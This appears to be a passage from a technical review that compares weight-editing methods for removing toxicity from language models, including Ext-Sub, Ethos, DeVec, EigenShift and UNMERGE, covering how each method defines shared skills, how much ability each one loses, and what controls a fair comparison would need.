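Dangerous knowledge and toxic language may need different removal methods. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) first tried to remove toxicity with a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge. The method trains the model so that its internal signals for unwanted text point in a fixed random direction, while its signals for ordinary text stay close to those of the original model. This reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%.

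They then trained a linear classifier in each of several layers of Llama 3.1 8B to recognize toxic text. If one direction represented toxicity throughout the model, the classifiers would have similar weights. Most pairs from different layers had cosines below 0.5, although the late layers resembled each other more. Low cosines are imperfect evidence against a single direction, because a classifier's weights also depend on which other features vary in its layer.

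Their second method uses a separate direction for each layer. With hᵢ as the signal at the last token of a toxic text in layer i, and wᵢ as that layer's classifier direction, training reduces

Σᵢ (hᵢ·wᵢ)².

The new method makes toxic text orthogonal to the toxic direction in every chosen layer, and a second term again protects ordinary text. Using nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model, it reduced toxicity by 6% to 24% across four models. The method changed both the directions and the number of layers, but a further test on Llama suggests that the number of layers matters, since training one or two layers left toxicity near its original level, while training three or more reduced it further on average.

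Llama improved the most of the four models, from 0.34 to 0.43 on a score that multiplies the absence of toxicity by MMLU accuracy above chance. The other three gained 0.02 or 0.03. Atil and colleagues used Wikipedia text to protect general ability and MMLU to measure it, and neither covers informal argument.

Ext-Sub, Ethos and DeVec split each weight matrix separately, so they can use a different toxic direction in each layer. However, they apply the same rule and threshold to every matrix, and the toxic share of a delta may vary with depth. Atil and colleagues found that the late layers usually carried the strongest toxic signal, but in Qwen 2.5 7B some of those layers moved away from the training goal. A rule tuned on one model may therefore protect the wrong layers in another.

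## What each method counts as shared, and what it preserves

All the methods compared here except plain subtraction are designed to preserve general skill, but they differ in how they identify it. The losses in the table come from toxicity edits, except in the row on opposite fine-tunes.

| Method | Reference it needs | Rule for "shared" | What it subtracts | Models tested | Abilities measured | Main loss found |
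|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | None | None | Whole toxic delta | GPT-2, OPT, LLaMA, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral | Perplexity, repetition, helpfulness, benchmarks | Perplexity from 5 to 132 (Mistral 7B) |
| Ext-Sub | Instruction-tuned expert | The part of a toxic row midway between it and the expert row | Rest of the toxic row | LLaMA, OPT-6.7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Repetition, knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, perplexity | Average of six scores from 25.1 to 22.6 (LLaMA-7B) |
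| Ethos | Fine-tune on non-toxic text, which it also adds | Small coefficients in the model's singular directions | Large coefficients | OPT up to 1.3B, Llama 2 7B | Perplexity, five benchmarks | Perplexity from 12.52 to 12.59 (OPT-1.3B) |
| Matched fine-tunes (Ethos without its filter) | Same as Ethos | Whatever cancels between the two deltas | Whole toxic delta, after adding the reference | Same as Ethos | Same as Ethos | Perplexity from 12.52 to 12.68 (OPT-1.3B) |
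| Opposite fine-tunes | Fine-tune on the opposite behaviour | Whatever cancels between the two deltas | Difference between the deltas | Llama 3.1 8B, on other traits | School mathematics | Accuracy from 77.1% to 0.3% in one of three edits |
| Subtraction and repair in rounds | Text representing skills to keep | None; later training restores lost skill | Successive forget modules | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Perplexity | Perplexity from 5.0 to 5.7 (Mistral 7B) |
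| DeVec | Pool of ten published fine-tunes | Output directions within about 23 degrees of the pool's | Rest of the toxic delta | Llama 2 7B | Mathematics, reasoning, knowledge, multilingual questions | Multilingual score from 48.1 to 44.4 in one of two edits |
| EigenShift | Toxic and non-toxic text, but no fine-tune | Output-layer directions with low toxicity scores | Part of the original output layer | Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon, MPT, GPT-2, GPT-J | Perplexity, knowledge, reasoning | Perplexity from 13.4 to 25.5 (GPT-J 6B) |

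### The rules contradict each other

The definitions of "shared" give different results when the toxic and reference deltas are at right angles. In that case, Ext-Sub treats half of the toxic delta as shared. DeVec treats none of it as shared if the deltas' output directions are also at right angles. Subtracting one fine-tune from the other cancels nothing.

If the toxic and reference deltas are exact opposites, DeVec treats the whole toxic delta as shared and preserves it, because it ignores signs. Subtracting matched fine-tunes doubles the toxic delta instead, since t − (−t) = 2t. If the reference delta is twice the toxic one, Ext-Sub and DeVec both treat the toxic delta as fully shared, but matching gives t − 2t = −t, and subtracting −t from the model makes it more toxic.

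The Ethos filter sorts the toxic delta's coefficients by size, so it doesn't depend directly on any of these angles. It would count a skill that both fine-tunes taught strongly as toxicity.

A newer rule replaces the yes-or-no decision with a sliding scale. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, run a model on examples to forget and examples to keep, and find the main directions of the signals entering each layer. In the exact solution to their equations, the method subtracts the model's learned response along each forget direction, multiplied by

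1 / (1 + γ + ρc²).

Here c is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the signals to keep, ρ sets the penalty for overlap, and γ limits the whole edit. With γ = 0 and ρ = 9, the method subtracts all of a direction with no overlap, 31% of one with a cosine of 0.5, and 10% of one with a cosine of 1. DeVec would subtract everything at a squared cosine of 0.84 and nothing at 0.86, whereas this method would subtract about 12% and 11%.

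The new rule also measures which directions real inputs use, and methods that use only the weights can't do that. But Tang and colleagues did not test the rule on toxicity.

### Would the style of internet comments survive?

If a toxic delta moves the model 3 units toward the style of internet comments (casual, blunt, unsourced) and 4 units toward abuse, in separate directions, plain subtraction at λ = 1 removes both shifts.

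Ext-Sub would remove style and abuse in the same proportion. At λ = 1 it subtracts half of the toxic row, or 1.5 units of style and 2 of abuse. It then strengthens the expert, but this probably restores little of the style because the expert learned from instructions and polished answers.

The Ethos filter would also classify the style as toxicity, because its 3 units are far above the threshold of 0.12 (3% of 4). The style would survive anyway if the reference delta contained 3 units of it. At λ = 0.6, Ethos would add 3 units and subtract 1.8, so the model would write slightly more like a commenter than before. Subtracting matched fine-tunes at equal strength would leave the style unchanged. Opposite fine-tunes would also leave it unchanged if both sets of examples were in that style.

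DeVec would probably subtract all of the casual style of web comments, because its pool has no model trained mainly on them. Adding one could change the result even if the toxic delta stayed the same. EigenShift's result depends on the non-toxic text used for comparison. If that text is formal, directions that favour casual words will get high toxicity scores.

Some evidence suggests that casual style and abuse share directions in real models. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, ran 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through Qwen3-0.6B and applied SVD to the differences in its internal signals. In one later layer, the tokens most associated with the main direction were mostly obscenities, but they also included "kinda" and "gotta". Removing that direction would make harmless casual sentences less likely too.

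Perplexity on non-toxic comments that the researchers had kept out of training would reveal this loss better than perplexity on Wikipedia text.

### What the evidence shows for each ability

Fluency has the most evidence, since most of these studies measured perplexity. Repetition has much less evidence. Of the papers that introduced Ext-Sub, Ethos and DeVec, only the Ext-Sub paper measures it.

Factual knowledge declined only a little, although raw MMLU scores understate the loss because guessing alone scores 25%. The strongest Ext-Sub toxicity edit reduced the Alpaca-GPT4 expert's margin above guessing by 17%. On Llama 2, DeVec reduced that margin by 12% to 13%, and plain subtraction reduced it by 23%.

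Arithmetic and reasoning need separate tests because a method can preserve the first while damaging the second. In the comparison by Damirchi and colleagues, plain subtraction left Llama 2's school mathematics score almost unchanged (14.6 before, 14.7 after) but cut its reasoning score on Big-Bench-Hard by nine points. Feature subtraction raised the mathematics score to 15.5 but cut the Big-Bench-Hard score from 39.0 to 15.7.

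The reasoning loss from Ext-Sub also depends on how the model has to answer. When Hu and colleagues asked for direct answers on Big-Bench-Hard, their strongest toxicity edits lowered the two experts' scores by 5.5 and 3.4 points. When the model could write out its reasoning first, the losses were 2.0 and 0.9 points. Some of the apparent reasoning loss may therefore be a reduced ability to give a short answer in the required form.

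Ext-Sub's worst arithmetic result comes from an edit meant to remove coding ability. When Xie and colleagues tested this edit on Mistral 7B, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 37.6% to 10.5% with Ext-Sub, but only to 33.7% with plain subtraction. Coding probably has more in common with arithmetic than toxicity does, so a toxicity edit may not cause the same damage.

Instruction-following has the least evidence, because few studies tested it after a toxicity edit. A result from Xie and colleagues suggests that it can fail completely. They asked Mistral to list the people, places and other items named in a passage, in an exact format. After plain subtraction aimed only at names of people, the model scored zero on all five types of item. It may have lost the ability to produce the format, since losing only people's names would not have reduced the other four scores to zero. Ext-Sub kept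 all five scores above zero, but it only halved the score for people, the intended target.

### How reasoning can fail while perplexity stays the same

Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens are easy. A mathematics solution can depend on a few hard tokens, and a single mistake can make the answer wrong.

Suppose a solution needs ten correct steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time. It then solves 74% of problems. If an edit lowers the accuracy on each step to 90%, the model solves only 35%. But if just one token in 20 decides a step and the edit doesn't affect the rest, perplexity on the mathematics text rises by less than 0.4%, from 6.00 to 6.02. Perplexity on Wikipedia might change even less, because Wikipedia contains fewer such tokens.

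The studies of toxicity edits do not document this pattern directly. Hu and colleagues found the reasoning losses but did not measure perplexity, citing "its uncertain scope". The opposite mismatch can also occur. When Singh and colleagues reran EigenShift on GPT-J, perplexity nearly doubled but average accuracy fell only slightly.

### Which figures can be compared across papers

Toxicity scores from different papers usually can't be compared, even for the same model and prompt collection. On RealToxicityPrompts, unedited Llama 2 7B scores 51.4 in the DeVec paper and 11.1% in the EigenShift paper. Differences in prompt selection, scoring and sampling can all produce such gaps.

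The 200-instruction test is the closest to a common standard, because three groups used it with the same toxic training pairs and classifier. In each group's best result, toxic answers fell from 20 to 6 with plain subtraction (counting only the toxic instructions), from 25 to 12 with Ext-Sub and from 21 to 10 with Ethos. The groups used different models and built their toxic deltas differently, so these results can't rank the methods. But they don't suggest that splitting the delta reduces toxicity further than subtracting the change from extra toxic training.

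Perplexity is comparable only between models that divide text into the same tokens. Suppose two models assign a passage the same total probability, with a natural logarithm of −1,000. If one divides the passage into 500 tokens and the other into 400, their perplexities are e² = 7.4 and e^2.5 = 12.2. The GPT-2 results from Ilharco and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues can be compared because both groups used the same model and Wikipedia collection. The OPT and Llama figures can't be compared with them.

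The same λ can also produce edits of different sizes, even apart from the factor of two between Ext-Sub and plain subtraction. A delta from light training is shorter than one from heavy training, so the same λ makes a smaller edit. Benchmark scores are more useful as changes from each paper's own starting model than as absolute values.

### Head-to-head tests and newer models

No published study appears to have tested any two of Ext-Sub, Ethos and DeVec on the same language model. In the nearest comparison, Gao and colleagues tested Ethos with and without its filter, which compared the small-coefficient rule with cancellation alone. Xie and colleagues compared Ext-Sub with their own subtraction and repair, but they trained the forget modules on different text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

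Tang and colleagues ran a broader comparison on image classifiers, making a model forget groups of five classes, such as kinds of tree, and comparing it with one retrained without those pictures. The retrained model classified 80.5% of test pictures correctly, compared with 72.8% for plain subtraction, 73.5% for NegMerge and 79.3% for the best version of their own method. All three edits reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to under 4%. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference in test accuracy to overlap between the subtracted deltas and the knowledge to be kept. Their method lost nearly all its advantage over simple projection when they removed the overlap penalty and readjusted the strength. Their only test on a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, involved forgetting facts.

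None of the methods that split a toxic delta appears to have a published toxicity test on a model released since the start of 2025. Kasliwal and colleagues used Gemma 3, a 2025 model, but to change refusals. Duan and colleagues did test detoxification on Qwen3, also from 2025, with a method that involves no toxic fine-tune. It scores the directions in each layer by how many of their top tokens appear on a list of bad words. It then combines the highest-scoring directions into one subspace and removes that subspace from the weights:

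W_new = (I − P)W,

where P projects onto the toxic subspace. In Qwen3-14B, this cut the average toxicity score from 0.469 to 0.214 and raised perplexity from 9.67 to 10.14. Editing the weights may not have been necessary, though. In Qwen3-8B, having the model examine its own output gave a score of 0.243, slightly better than the edit's 0.253, and left perplexity almost unchanged.

### Controls for a fair comparison

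A fair test would give every method the same starting model and toxic delta, and would include subtraction of the whole delta as a baseline. It would also need at least four controls:

- **Equal toxicity reduction.** Researchers should adjust each method's strength on separate prompts until all the edited models are about equally toxic, then compare their abilities. This takes large samples. Near a toxicity ratio of 10%, a two-point gap reaches two standard errors only with about 1,800 independent outputs per method.
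- **A reference-only edit.** This adds the non-toxic fine-tune and subtracts nothing. If it works as well as the full method, the toxic fine-tune is unnecessary.
- **An amplified-expert edit.** This strengthens the expert as much as Ext-Sub does, again without subtracting anything.
- **A random subspace of equal size.** This removes as many random directions as the method removes toxic ones. It tests whether the choice of directions matters.

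Duan and colleagues ran the random-subspace control on four models. In Qwen3-8B, removing random directions left toxicity at 0.462, compared with 0.452 before editing, but raised perplexity from 10.60 to 13.83. Removing the toxic subspace raised perplexity only to 11.38. Removing random directions also raised perplexity more in the other three models, so the directions in the toxic subspace were more relevant to toxicity and less important for ordinary text than random ones.

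For DeVec, the random directions should come from the toxic delta's own output space. If a delta uses 256 of 4,096 directions, then on average 100 directions drawn from the full space would contain about 2% of its squared length, while 100 drawn from the 256 would contain about 39%. Researchers should also repeat the draw several times, because one draw might include a direction the model needs.
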